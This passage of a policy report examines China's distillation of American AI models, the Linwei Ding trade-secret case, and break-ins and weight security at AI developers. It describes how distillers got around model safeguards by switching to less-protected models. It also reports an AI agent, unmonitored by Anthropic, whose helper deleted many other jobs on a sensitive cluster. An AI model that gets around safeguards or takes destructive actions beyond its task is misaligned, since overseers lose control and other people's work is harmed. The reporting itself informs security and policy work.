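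A watermark would be better evidence. Some developers hide a statistical pattern in their models' text, and the pattern can carry over into another model trained on that text. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in July that the US government had found watermarks from American models in many Chinese ones. But the test is not easy to run without knowing the pattern, so the public again has to take the result on trust.

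### The government's case and the claim about Kimi K3

The White House made its accusation on 23 April in a memo by Michael Kratsios, director of its Office of Science and Technology Policy. The memo described coordinated campaigns that "systematically extract capabilities from American AI models", as quoted in ASIS International's *U.S. Government Claims China is Engaged in ‘Industrial-Scale Campaign’*. Kratsios said the campaigns let foreign companies release models that appear to match American ones at a fraction of the cost, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). President Trump was due in Beijing the following month, so the memo was also a negotiating move.

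On 8 September, two days before Anthropic's second report, the National Security Agency, the cyber defence agency CISA and the FBI published a much more detailed document, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). It says DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, Z.AI and another developer, StepFun, have taken billions of tokens (words or parts of words) from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. It calls distillation the "critical core" of their development work.

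The advisory also says that the US$5.6 million training cost that made DeepSeek famous is misleading because it leaves out the cost of distilled data. Stan (2026), in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, calls this the advisory's sharpest line. The agencies may be right, but DeepSeek's technical report presented the figure only as the cost of the final training run, excluding earlier research and experiments.

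Some details in the advisory don't fit together. It says that DeepSeek distilled several American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1. But DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025, and the listed models include GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which OpenAI and Anthropic released in August and September 2025. The agencies may have meant later versions of the DeepSeek models, or they may have combined several campaigns into one account. The models listed for Moonshot include GPT-oss-20b, which OpenAI published for anyone to download and build on. These problems don't refute the main accusation, but they are a reason to be careful with the specifics.

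Moonshot took "significant" data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, the open-weight model it released in July 2026. Fable 5 had come out only in June, and the Commerce Department's order took it off the market from 12 June to 1 July, so Moonshot had a few days in June and at most a few weeks in July to collect answers. It could have used them in the last stages of training, but they would have come too late to shape the months of work before.

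Anthropic's report does not support the claim about Fable. According to the report, only one case of misuse, a distillation case, involved Anthropic's most capable class of models. The report describes Z.AI trying to copy Fable's hacking skills, but its account of Moonshot is about Opus, the next tier down. The agencies may have had other information, for instance about transcripts that Moonshot bought. Moonshot denies the charge and says Kimi K3 came from its own innovations. On the public evidence, Moonshot probably distilled Claude, but the claim about Fable rests on the agencies' word.

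### Military uses

Cheung's study for Jamestown reviewed dozens of Chinese academic and industry papers from 2024 to 2026. Reuters checked this literature and found about two dozen more military-linked cases, bringing its review to more than 80 papers and patents. The Citizen published Reuters' findings in *Chinese military researchers use US AI models to develop defence systems*.

In the clearest case, researchers at Unit 96941 of the People's Liberation Army, the Chinese armed forces, had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 summarise software code and trained a Chinese model on the summaries. They could not send classified material to a commercial American model, so they wanted a Chinese model that could do the same job inside military networks. They reported no significant difference in quality between the two models' summaries. At North University of China, which has close links to the weapons industry,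 researchers used Claude 3 Haiku to generate training data for a program that classifies text for social media monitoring.

These are small systems for narrow jobs, and their teacher models were American ones from 2024 or earlier. Cheung notes that Chinese military journals publish one or two years after the work, so current projects are probably more ambitious. Some of the cases in the Reuters review may not involve American models, since any military would use distillation to shrink its own models. The National University of Defense Technology used it to fit an image-processing model on a drone, and the Academy of Military Sciences did something similar for recognising targets at sea.

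China's military may gain more from distillation by using Chinese companies' models than by distilling American models itself. Wildeford's *China Is Reverse-Engineering America's Best AI Models* cites a Georgetown University study of over 9,000 Chinese military requests for proposals from 2023 and 2024. The study found the military trying to build AI into command, intelligence and targeting, including with DeepSeek's models. If those models learned some of their skills from Claude or GPT, the military gets those skills by using them.

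Anthropic found that Moonshot and DeepSeek had passed some of their customers' requests to Claude and presented Claude's answers as their own models' work. Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 requests this way in ten days. One user, whom Anthropic thinks was probably affiliated with the Chinese military, believed they were using Moonshot's Kimi when they uploaded surveillance records of one person from hundreds of cameras in Chengdu. The user wanted to know whether the person was behaving abnormally. DeepSeek relayed requests that exposed working credentials for a Russian government database. The practice let an American company see Chinese and Russian state work without the customers' knowledge.

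In November Reuters widened its search to more than 300 documents, including corporate disclosures, recruitment notices and government papers. Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026) concludes that Chinese organisations are finding more sophisticated ways to use American models' output and that China hopes to offset the chip controls this way. Other people can read these documents, unlike Anthropic's logs. They are good evidence that the practice is widespread and deliberate, though readers can learn little from a job advertisement about how much a model improved.

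### Capability without safeguards

Anthropic's main safety argument is that its safeguards do not carry over to a distilled model. Filters and monitoring run on the developer's own servers, so a model trained on the answers does not acquire them. A model's habit of refusing dangerous requests could in principle carry over, but a company that collects answers about programming collects very few refusals.

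Anthropic also claims, based on its own research, that a student model can gain dangerous biological or hacking abilities even when the harvested answers contain little about either subject. It says this happens because distillation transfers general reasoning, which helps with nearly everything. If that is right, a developer cannot solve the problem by blocking only dangerous topics. Outsiders would need to see the experiments to judge how large the effect is.

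Before releasing its GLM 5.3 model, Z.AI tried to copy the hacking skills of American models. Fable's safeguards in that area degraded the results so much that Z.AI gave up on it. Its staff switched to the older Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's top model, specifically because they thought the safeguards there were weaker, according to Anthropic. Safeguards against misuse therefore also protect against copying, but a distiller can switch to whichever strong model has the weakest safeguards.

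A company that reached the same ability through its own research could also release a model without safeguards, and a company that trains a distilled model can add them, so distillation alone does not explain why a Chinese model lacks safeguards. Distillation shortens the time available to build defences. A second company may acquire a dangerous skill months after the first developed it, before those defences exist, and if the second company publishes its model's weights, the skill becomes available to everyone.

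### How much of China's progress it explains

Accounts differ on how much Chinese companies' progress depends on distillation. The American agencies call it the core of the companies' work. Anthropic says the companies' advances depend "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models, while Moonshot credits its own innovations. The summary of Cheung's study calls distillation essential to the rise of Chinese models, but the conclusion says its role is not decisive.

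*How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, from AI researcher Nathan Lambert's newsletter Interconnects, argues that the benefit of distillation depends on the skill. A company that lacks a full training process for some ability can make a very large jump by distilling the best model in that area. But most distillation, in Lambert's view, is "rather benign", such as having a model clean and refine data that the company already has, which several American models could do. *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* (Sokhansanj, 2026) argues that governments should find out how much distillation adds to the threat before they lock in new restrictions.

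Anthropic trained two versions of a model on Claude Opus 4.8's output, one on its full reasoning and the other on summaries of that reasoning. *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, a Chinese-language news report by 许, gives their scores on SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether models can fix real software faults. The version trained on full reasoning scored 80.4% and the one trained on summaries scored 71.8%, so losing the full reasoning raised the failure rate from 19.6% to 28.2%. Even so, the weaker version solved about nine tenths as many problems as the stronger one. The comparison does not show what the model could have scored without any help from Claude, which is needed to judge how much distillation helps.

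Distillation does not supply the chips needed for the first stage of training or for serving customers. It passes on skills the teacher model already has, so it is much better for catching up than for overtaking. Trevor Koverko, co-founder of the AI data company Sapien, describes it as moving selected capabilities into a cheaper system and says it does not make the copier independent of the best models.

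Distillation helps explain why the lead is, by Dan Wang's estimate, only six to nine months. Competitors can start learning from a new model once its developer sells access to it, and MiniMax took a day to do so. Anthropic has seen no distillation attempts on Mythos 5, which it does not offer to the general public. A developer that wants to keep its lead therefore has a reason to hold back its best models, which also denies them to customers who would have used them lawfully.

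Wildeford argues that the effect will grow as AI systems do more AI research, because a distilled model gives its owner a better starting point for the next one. According to Anthropic's September report, Alibaba staff have already used Claude more directly, to help build the environments in which they train models and to assist with research on model design. This is not distillation in the strict sense, because it would have helped Alibaba even if nobody had saved Claude's answers for training.

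Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses and favours export controls, so it has an interest in the higher estimates. In February it argued that rapid Chinese advances did not prove the controls had failed, because so much of the progress came from American models. That might be true, but it gives supporters of the controls a way to dismiss evidence against them. Anthropic also argues that distillation at scale needs advanced chips, which is only partly right. The copier needs chips to train the student model, but Anthropic generates the answers on chips that it runs or rents.

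Some of the Chinese replies are about fairness. China's government accuses Washington of "hegemonism" and says that American companies have benefited from similar practices. Fortune's (2026) report on the February accusations made a related comparison, noting that Anthropic had agreed in September 2025 to pay US$1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors who accused it of downloading books in bulk from pirate libraries to train its models. The settlement weakens Anthropic's moral position, but it is not evidence of how much Chinese models learned from Claude.

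### The October defences as a partial test

If distillation is the core of Chinese development, cutting it off should slow the Chinese companies down. Anthropic announced in October that it had come close to doing so for its own models. Its *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reports that new methods had reduced the data distillers harvested by around 90% to 99%, but describes the evidence as early. Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) quotes the company describing the same reduction as 10 to 100 times fewer reasoning tokens.

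The figure includes only the extraction that Anthropic detects, so a campaign it missed would not raise the number. It also covers only the written record of Claude's reasoning, and the experiment with summaries suggests that a student model can learn a good deal without the full record. A company can also keep using material collected before the defences were introduced, or turn to another developer's models, as Z.AI did. Anthropic urges other developers to adopt similar defences for that reason.

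The possible delay to Z.AI's next flagship model is the closest thing to a test so far. The Business Times, in its headline, blamed both the chip rules and the crackdown on distillation. A delay would fit the view that Z.AI had come to depend on American models' answers. It would fit equally well with a shortage of rented chips, since the new limits on renting came only five weeks after Anthropic's announcement. The two causes are hard to separate even in principle, because each makes the other worse. For example, if Z.AI now had to generate its own reasoning data, that would take compute it may have planned to rent, which could slow its training.

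Better evidence should be available in 2027. If Chinese models still trail by six to nine months after a year of effective defences, distillation mattered less than the American agencies claim. This test will work only if the other leading developers close the same gap in their defences and the rental rule stays roughly as it is, and neither is certain.

### What the defences cost and what governments threaten

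Some of Anthropic's defenses against distillation also burden honest customers. Claude now summarizes its reasoning instead of showing it in full, which makes it harder for developers to find out why an answer went wrong. Customers with new accounts have less freedom to edit earlier parts of a conversation, and some have had to update their software. Anthropic may ask a customer for proof of identity if the account shows signs of abuse, and it closes the account if the customer doesn't provide it.

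Anthropic's filters also stop some innocent requests. The company puts the false-alarm rate below 0.1%, but a software agent may send hundreds of requests in one job. If each request had an independent 0.1% chance of setting off the filter, a job of 200 requests would set it off at least once about 18% of the time. The true figure should be lower, because 0.1% is an upper limit and false alarms probably cluster in a few unusual kinds of work, which would be interrupted more often. Since 24 September Anthropic has also charged for requests that the filters block.

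许 reports that Anthropic banned tens of thousands of accounts, some less than two hours after they began extracting data, and gave up what it called meaningful revenue on trillions of tokens. Distillers pay for access, so a developer earns more in the short run by ignoring them. Anthropic's willingness to give up that money is some evidence that it believes its own claims about the harm.

The security agencies' advisory suggests that developers subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers, so that the stolen data is less useful. This could harm honest customers more than refusals do. A customer who is wrongly refused knows that something has gone wrong, but one who gets a slightly worse answer does not, and might build it into a product or a piece of research. The measure would therefore need a much lower false-alarm rate than a filter does.

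Breaking a company's terms of use is not necessarily a crime, and a Chinese court is unlikely to enforce American terms against Alibaba. Cheung cites a scholar at Xiangtan University who considers the clauses against distillation practically unenforceable, because copyright protects how something is expressed, not the abilities that distillation copies. The same scholar proposes a Chinese law allowing Chinese companies to distil foreign models for a set fee, even if the foreign companies object.

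The US government is considering punishment instead. On 22 April, the day before the White House memo, the House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously passed the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act. According to CNAS (2026), a report by the Center for a New American Security, the bill would direct the government to identify, punish and deter companies that extract American models' capabilities without authorisation. The full House and the Senate would both have to pass it before the new Congress begins in January 2027, when unfinished bills lapse. The White House memo also promised steps to hold the foreign companies accountable.

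How much such sanctions would hurt depends on the company. Chip controls and Anthropic's own rules already deny Chinese developers what they would most like to buy from the United States, so a small laboratory with mostly Chinese customers has little more to lose. But Alibaba sells goods and cloud services around the world, and restrictions on its foreign partners or its access to finance could cost it far more than Claude's answers are worth. Those restrictions would also hurt American companies that do business with Alibaba. Martindale reported in September that China had warned of "countermeasures" if the United States tries to constrain Chinese AI models.

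## An insider at Google: the Linwei Ding case

A rival can learn many of a model's skills from its answers, but not how the developer keeps thousands of chips working on one job. Companies keep that knowledge in internal documents, which an employee with the right access can take. Linwei Ding, a Google software engineer, took files about the company's AI supercomputers while he was looking for work in China and later founding a company there. In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted him of stealing trade secrets and of economic espionage. The judge threw out the espionage convictions in August and sentenced him in September to one day less than a year in prison.

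### The files and the Chinese companies

Google hired Ding, a Chinese national, in 2019 to write software that helps AI chips run efficiently in its data centres. According to the Justice Department's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), he took confidential files from 21 May 2022 to 2 May 2023.

Counts of the material differ. The indictment gives more than 1,000 files. Prosecutors later cited 1,255 documents and an estimated 14,000 pages, according to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case*. The Justice Department's announcement of the verdict, *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, gives only "more than two thousand pages". The lower page count probably covers only the documents that prosecutors presented as trade secrets. There were 105 of these, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty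 of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026).

The indictment sorts the secrets into seven categories. They cover the design of Google's own AI chips (TPUs), the machines that hold them, and the machines Google builds around graphics chips bought from another company. They also cover the software that distributes work among the chips, and a custom network card and its software. None of the categories includes model weights.

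On 13 June 2022, about three weeks after he took the first files, Ding began receiving emails from the head of Rongshu, a young Beijing company that planned to make software to speed up AI work on graphics chips. Rongshu had offered him the post of chief technology officer at about US$14,800 a month, plus a bonus and shares. By May 2023 he had founded his own company, Shanghai Zhisuan Technology, to build software for managing large groups of AI chips. A Chinese start-up programme, MiraclePlus, gave Zhisuan seed money for a 7% stake, and Ding pitched the company to investors in Beijing that November. One Zhisuan document mentioned experience with Google's platform of ten thousand chips and added, "we just need to replicate and upgrade it". Ding did not tell Google about either company.

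In December 2023 Ding prepared an application to a talent programme in Shanghai, one of the state schemes that pay researchers to bring their expertise to China. He wrote that his product would help give China "computing power infrastructure capabilities that are on par with the international level".

### Getting more from a limited stock

A large training run divides its calculations among thousands of chips, which have to exchange results constantly. Chips sit idle when the network is slow or the software divides the work badly. Breakdowns add to the delay. If each chip failed once in five years on average, a group of 10,000 would have five or six failures a day, and the software would have to work around each one and restart the job from its last saved state.

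Better management therefore works like extra hardware. If a company gets useful work from its 10,000 chips 40% of the time, raising that to 60% would be worth as much as buying 5,000 more chips, and no export control would apply. The network designs could also have been useful, because Chinese engineers needed to move data quickly between the chips Nvidia had made for China, which had slow links, and between Huawei's weaker chips.

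The TPU designs would have been much less useful than the material on graphics chips. China could not easily manufacture Google's TPUs, because the controls also restrict chipmaking machinery. Zhisuan could have applied the graphics chip material more directly, to Nvidia hardware already in China or rented abroad, but engineers would still have had to turn the design documents into working programs and adapt the methods to other machines. Prosecutors told the jury that the files let Ding "skip huge parts of the design process".

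The public record shows no Zhisuan supercomputer built on Google's methods, and Ding's lawyer, Grant Fondo, told jurors that his client never used, transferred or tried to sell the documents. The clearest gain on record is MiraclePlus's investment, which Ding's years at Google might have attracted without the stolen files. The case is good evidence that a determined employee can take this kind of knowledge, but it gives no reason to think the theft shortened China's lag.

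### From fourteen convictions to seven

Police arrested Ding in March 2024, and the February 2025 indictment charged him with seven counts of theft of trade secrets and seven of economic espionage, one of each for every category of trade secret. For theft, prosecutors had to prove that he intended the secrets to economically benefit someone other than Google and knew that this would injure Google. For espionage, they had to prove that he intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government, a body it controls or one of its agents.

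The espionage offence does not require a government to have ordered the theft or received anything. Ding asked Judge Vince Chhabria to dismiss the charges for lack of such government involvement, but Chhabria refused, according to Courthouse News' *Ex-Google employee must face charges of stealing AI secrets* (2025). Chhabria accepted that the benefit to a government could be strategic or reputational, and that an internal memo about selling Zhisuan's services to public bodies was enough for the charges to proceed. But he already thought it "dubious" that Ding wanted to help the Chinese state rather than himself.

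The trial opened on 12 January 2026. Ding's lawyers argued that Google and the prosecutors were turning workplace rules into crimes. "You are not here to decide whether Linwei was a bad employee", defence lawyer Lora Krsulich told the jury, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google Engineer Disputes AI Secrets in China Espionage Trial* (2026). The law protects a trade secret only if its owner takes reasonable measures to keep it secret. The defence said that over 160,000 employees and contractors could open many of the documents and that Google labelled them inconsistently. Prosecutors had said in the indictment that only staff whose jobs required it could see the seven categories. Both statements could be true, since Ding took many documents that prosecutors did not call trade secrets.

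On 29 January, after three hours of deliberation, the jury found him guilty on all 14 counts. In doing so, it accepted that he intended or knew the theft would benefit the Chinese government or a body it controls. Besides the talent application, prosecutors had shown that he planned to help two state-controlled entities, one with an AI supercomputer and the other with custom chips.

That part of the verdict did not stand because the charges covered thefts between June 2022 and 17 April 2023, while the evidence of Ding's plans with state bodies came from September to December 2023. At a hearing in June 2026, Chhabria called it a "real stretch" to infer from the later conduct what Ding had intended during the thefts. Prosecutors replied that Ding might have had the plan from the start, and that he was continuing the same crime when he put the files on his own computer in December 2023. Chhabria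 answered that they had never told the jury that the December act was a theft.

On 20 August the judge acquitted Ding of all seven espionage counts but let the theft convictions stand, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). In his order, quoted in MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026), he found no sign that Ding's colleagues in China had government ties or that Ding meant to give the secrets to any official. The Justice Department is appealing. If it wins, the restored verdict would establish Ding's intent, but not that any state directed the theft or gained from it.

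Each theft count carried up to ten years in prison. On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one year minus a day in prison, followed by two years of supervised release, and ordered Ding to pay nearly US$190,000 in restitution (Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). Chhabria had described the theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" (Law360, *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*). Ding is appealing too, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

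On 19 October the US State Department imposed sanctions, which need no jury verdict, on Zhisuan, MiraclePlus and three companies linked to MiraclePlus. It said Zhisuan had knowingly engaged in or benefited from significant theft of trade secrets. China's commerce ministry replied that the country's AI achievements had nothing to do with stealing, according to ABC News' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026).

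### Other thefts, and whether a state was behind them

Employees were taking chip secrets to Chinese companies before the October 2022 controls. Peter Kisang Kim, an engineer at the American chip company Broadcom, pleaded guilty on 10 May 2022, eleven days before Ding took his first file. Kim had consulted Broadcom's secrets while working for a Chinese start-up, and a judge sentenced him to eight months in prison, according to the Justice Department's *Former Broadcom Engineer Sentenced To Eight Months In Prison*. He was convicted only of theft, and the beneficiary was a private company.

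The state's connection was plainer in the case of Fujian Jinhua, a state-owned maker of memory chips. Prosecutors indicted it in 2018, together with a Taiwanese manufacturer, over secrets belonging to the American company Micron. But a judge acquitted Fujian Jinhua of conspiracy and economic espionage after a trial without a jury, as Daily Journal's *Chinese chipmaker acquitted of economic espionage* reported. In July 2026, the Justice Department dropped a 15-year-old espionage case against Pangang, a state-owned company outside the chip industry, according to Sidley's *DOJ Ends 15-Year-Old Economic Espionage Case*.

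Prosecutors had more success against Huawei. On 24 November 2026 a jury convicted the company of conspiring to steal trade secrets and to evade American sanctions on Iran, but acquitted it on part of the case, according to *Chinese Tech giant Huawei convicted of stealing trade secrets* (Davis, 2026). The verdict concerns Huawei's rise in telecommunications equipment, not its AI chips, and is not a finding against the Chinese government.

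So far, none of these AI and chip cases has produced a verdict that a state was behind the theft and that still stands. American prosecutors can prove such a link with enough evidence, as they did in 2021, when a jury convicted Xu Yanjun, a Chinese intelligence officer, of plotting to steal aircraft-engine technology. The AI and chip cases are a poor sample of what governments do, because a careful intelligence service is harder to catch than an engineer who pitches his plans to investors.

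Ding started more than four months before the controls took effect, which weakens the idea that they created the problem. The controls may have raised the price of what he took, because a customer who cannot buy more chips will pay more for ways to use the ones it has, but there is no direct evidence of that in the case.

### What Google missed

Google took reasonable care by ordinary standards. According to the indictment, it logged file transfers, restricted access to sensitive documents, used software and analysts to look for suspicious activity, and limited network access for employees travelling to China. Ding had signed an agreement not to take competing work.

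Even so, Google took 19 months to discover the main theft. It first noticed a problem when Ding took more files in early December 2023, while he was in China. On 8 December he told an investigator that he wanted a record of his own work and did not intend to leave. He also signed a statement that he had deleted everything. He resigned on 26 December. Three days later Google learned that he had given a pitch at a public event in Beijing as another company's chief executive. It cut off his access and searched its records of his past activity, which revealed the files he had taken since May 2022. Google had held this evidence long before anyone acted on it.

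Restricting access would have been only limited help, because Ding's job gave him legitimate access to the systems he copied. Monitoring for unusual copying and checking for undisclosed outside work would have addressed his conduct more directly.

Developers have since tightened their rules. The Financial Times reported in 2024 that Google and OpenAI were vetting staff and job applicants more closely, and in 2025 that OpenAI had limited which employees could see its most sensitive projects. Anthropic has required a second person's approval for access to its model weights. That works well for weights, which few people ever need to copy, but it would be impractical for design documents, which hundreds of engineers may read every day. Dividing engineers into sealed groups also slows their work on shared problems. Developers still have a legal reason to accept some of these drawbacks, because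 loose access lets a thief's lawyers make the same argument that Ding's lawyers made.

### The cost in suspicion

Closer vetting can easily become suspicion of people born in China. At a hearing in April 2025, Chhabria said he "can't shake the feeling" that prosecutors would not have brought the case if it had involved a different country, according to Law360's *USA v. Ding*. He still let the case go to trial, and in June 2026 he rejected Ding's claim that prosecutors had improperly excluded jurors of Chinese descent, Law360 reported.

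From 2018 to 2022 the Justice Department ran the China Initiative, a programme of prosecutions over economic espionage and undisclosed ties to China. In September 2021 a judge acquitted one defendant, University of Tennessee professor Anming Hu, on every charge (LexisNexis, *Prof. Anming Hu Acquitted*, 2021).

Screening by origin would also work badly. If a company had 2,000 Chinese-born engineers, two of them thieves, a check that caught 90% of thieves and wrongly flagged 2% of honest people would flag about 40 innocent engineers and two guilty ones. These numbers are invented, but as long as thieves are rare, most of the people flagged will be innocent. Some of them will leave, taking what they know with them, and Chinese companies can then hire them lawfully. A developer could lose more knowledge that way than Ding took.

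## Breaking into AI companies: the public record and the RAND study of model weights

Linwei Ding copied documents about Google's computers but no model weights. Anyone who steals a model's weights can run the model without paying to train it. As of early December 2026, no company or government has publicly confirmed that a state has stolen a leading model's weights, but intruders have broken into leading developers or their suppliers several times. Anthropic says its defences do not aim to stop the most capable states.

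### Break-ins on the public record

In January 2010, before the current AI industry existed, Google announced that attackers in China had broken into its systems and stolen intellectual property.

The best-known intrusion at a newer developer happened in early 2023, when a hacker got into an internal forum where OpenAI employees discussed their research, and stole details of how the company designs its technology. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and keeps its models. Executives told the staff and the board in April 2023, but the public did not learn of the breach until The New York Times reported it in July 2024. The executives did not tell the FBI either, because they believed the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government, although the FBI was best placed to check this.

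The clearest publicly known attempt by a suspected Chinese group to break into an AI company failed. In October 2024, OpenAI reported that hackers it believed to be based in China had sent its employees phishing emails, which try to trick recipients into giving an attacker access. OpenAI said its filters stopped the messages before they reached employees' work accounts.

More recent incidents have mostly come through suppliers. In November 2025 OpenAI disclosed that an intruder at Mixpanel, which analysed traffic on OpenAI's website, had taken the names and email addresses of some business customers. In April 2026 a few contractors at companies that label data for Anthropic got hold of a key that gave them access to Anthropic's models, including Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had kept from the public because of its hacking ability. They had access to Mythos Preview for about two weeks.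 Anthropic learned of this from an outside tip, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's summary, Anthropic cut the contractors off within 90 minutes of finding out, and they did not reach the weights.

Friendly hackers have gone further. Rao (2026), in *AI cybersecurity risks explode as Claude used to break into ChatGPT*, reported in September that participants in a bug-hunting programme had used Anthropic's model against OpenAI's product. In October, testers got into Anthropic's Slack, its staff chat service, through flaws in other companies' software. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #192*, called it the scariest of that month's hacks and noted that OpenAI relies on Slack too. The OpenAI forum breach also involved staff discussions, so a hostile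 intruder in either company's Slack could probably find research secrets there without getting near a model.

Model weights have leaked before, but through people who had permission to use them. In March 2023 someone posted the weights of Meta's LLaMA model online after Meta had shared them with selected researchers. In January 2024 the French developer Mistral confirmed that a customer's employee had leaked one of Mistral's models. RAND (2024), an American research institute, counts these as one known case, and arguably two, of an irreversible leak. Neither leak is known to have involved a state.

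### Whether anyone would know

The lack of a confirmed theft is only weak evidence that no state has succeeded. Google took 19 months to discover what Ding had taken, and he was not a trained spy. In another incident that ai.rud.is describes, an Anthropic employee gave an AI agent a task on a computer cluster with very sensitive resources. The company's automated monitoring covered neither the employee's use of AI nor the agent's helpers. Anthropic found out only because one helper deleted many other jobs, and a careful thief would not leave such an obvious sign.

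A state would also have reason to keep a stolen model to itself. Banerjee, in *Why Steal Model Weights?*, points out that a developer could train a model to react to a secret phrase, then use the phrase to test whether a rival's product was a copy. A state that offered the stolen model to the public would therefore risk exposing the theft, but it could avoid this risk by using the model only inside an intelligence service.

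There is also some evidence against theft. The weights of a leading model run to terabytes, and RAND notes that this makes unauthorised copying easier to notice than the theft of a few documents. The best published Chinese models are also still months behind the American ones. This lag makes it unlikely that Chinese companies are selling stolen copies of the newest American models, but we can infer little from it about what the Chinese state might have in private.

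### RAND's five levels

Developers, officials and journalists now usually describe the security of model weights using a scale from RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights*, published in May 2024. RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts, including 14 senior staff at leading AI companies and six government security specialists. They identified 38 distinct routes of attack, according to a publication of the same title by Irregular, co-author Dan Lahav's security company. The researchers then estimated which kinds of attacker could use each route, and defined five security levels, each meant to stop a more capable class of attacker than the last.

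| Security level | Attacker it should stop | People | Time | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | 1 | several days | up to US$1,000 |
| 2 | Professional criminals looking for easy targets | 1 | several weeks | up to US$10,000 |
| 3 | Cybercrime gangs and insiders | 10 | several months | up to US$1 million |
| 4 | Routine operations by leading state hacking services | 100 | a year | up to US$10 million |
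| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 | years | up to US$1 billion |

Moving from level 3 to level 4 adds more than money, because a state also brings legal cover, agents and access to communications networks. From level 4 to level 5, the budget rises a hundredfold. RAND cites estimates of US$78 million for training GPT-4 and nearly US$200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, so at 2024 prices a level 5 operation could cost several times as much as training the model it was meant to steal. A government that could buy enough chips would train its own model instead, but a state denied computing power cannot choose this freely and so has a stronger reason to pay for theft.

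The levels on this scale are expert judgements. RAND called the security systems it proposed for each level preliminary benchmarks, and a developer that adopts all of them could still make mistakes in using them. The scale's main advantage is that it lets a company and a government talk about the same attacker. It also forced companies to consider attacks by states, which commercial security plans often ignored.

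When an interim version of the RAND study appeared in 2023, its lead author, Sella Nevo, thought it "eminently plausible" that models would matter greatly for national security within two years, according to VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights*. The US government's order against Anthropic's two best models came in June 2026, about six months after those two years ended.

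A thief might also want a developer's research knowledge. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (July 2026) applied the same five-level method to it and identified 44 routes of attack. Research knowledge is harder to protect than weights because it is spread across code, documents, messages and people's memories, and someone can pass on part of it in a short conversation. Most leading developers may already come close to the lower levels of protection. The higher levels have to cover places like the OpenAI forum and Anthropic's Slack, where researchers need to talk freely.

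### Where the developers stand

On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that outside assessments had placed both OpenAI and Anthropic at level 3 or slightly below. According to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*, the newspaper's sources were two people familiar with the matter. Brianna Rosen, a former official of the US National Security Council who has studied both companies' security, told the newspaper that neither fully met level 3, and that this was "well below what you need" against a state like China.

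Reuters could not verify the report. Anthropic replied that RAND had made the assessments without access to its internal systems. That is a fair objection to the exact rating, since an outsider can miss both strengths and weaknesses in a company's defences. But Anthropic agrees with the assessors about states. In its August risk report, it said that its protections for weights aim to stop cybercriminals, politically motivated hackers and corporate spies. It said they do not cover sophisticated insiders or states that attack through previously unknown software flaws, and that no leading developer could yet stop such attackers. The gap in protection against insiders may help explain a rating just below level 3, because RAND's level 3 is supposed to stop some insiders as well as gangs.

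In the same report, Anthropic listed ten controls on its weights, including the two-person approval rule and limits on how much data can leave its systems. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic removed the caveats on six of the ten from the public version, without saying which six. Hiding weaknesses from attackers makes sense, but outsiders then cannot tell how much protection the controls provide.

Neither OpenAI nor Google has published a comparable admission about its own weights. The safety framework that Google's AI laboratory published in September 2025 recommends RAND's level 2 for models that could give serious help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, level 3 for models that greatly speed up AI research, and level 4 for models that could automate it. Google did not say which level it had reached. OpenAI's framework of April 2025 uses its own categories. OpenAI would halt work on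 a model in the strictest category until it had defined adequate security for it.

The levels matter more as the models improve. In its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of safety goals, Anthropic considers it plausible that AI could automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large, top-tier research teams as soon as early 2027. Google recommends level 4 for a model that could automate AI research, one level above where the December assessments put Anthropic. Anthropic plans a major strengthening of its internal systems and aims to complete "a strong majority" of the improvements by 1 July 2027. The company expects to have met most of its goals by the time such models exist, but on these dates the models could come first.

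Anthropic also expects theft to become more tempting. It argued in August that each legitimate way of getting at a model's abilities is becoming harder to use, because developers are checking customers' identities and making distillation less productive. The same reasoning applies to chips. A Chinese developer that can no longer rent enough Nvidia hardware in Malaysia, or learn enough from Claude's answers, has more to gain from stealing the model itself. American efforts to close the other routes could therefore lead to more attempts to steal model weights, while the developers say they cannot stop a capable state.

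### What a stolen model is worth to a state short of chips

Stealing a model's finished weights removes the need to train it. With them, Huawei's Horinger campus could skip the training run that would take it about 430 days and use all its chips for inference.

Inference still needs compute for every answer, so the shortage would limit how many copies of a model a state could run. If Horinger has 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2 and both sites ran only copies of the same model, Horinger could run about seven for every hundred there. For the two countries as a whole, where the ratio is six or seven to one, the figure would be about 15 for every hundred.

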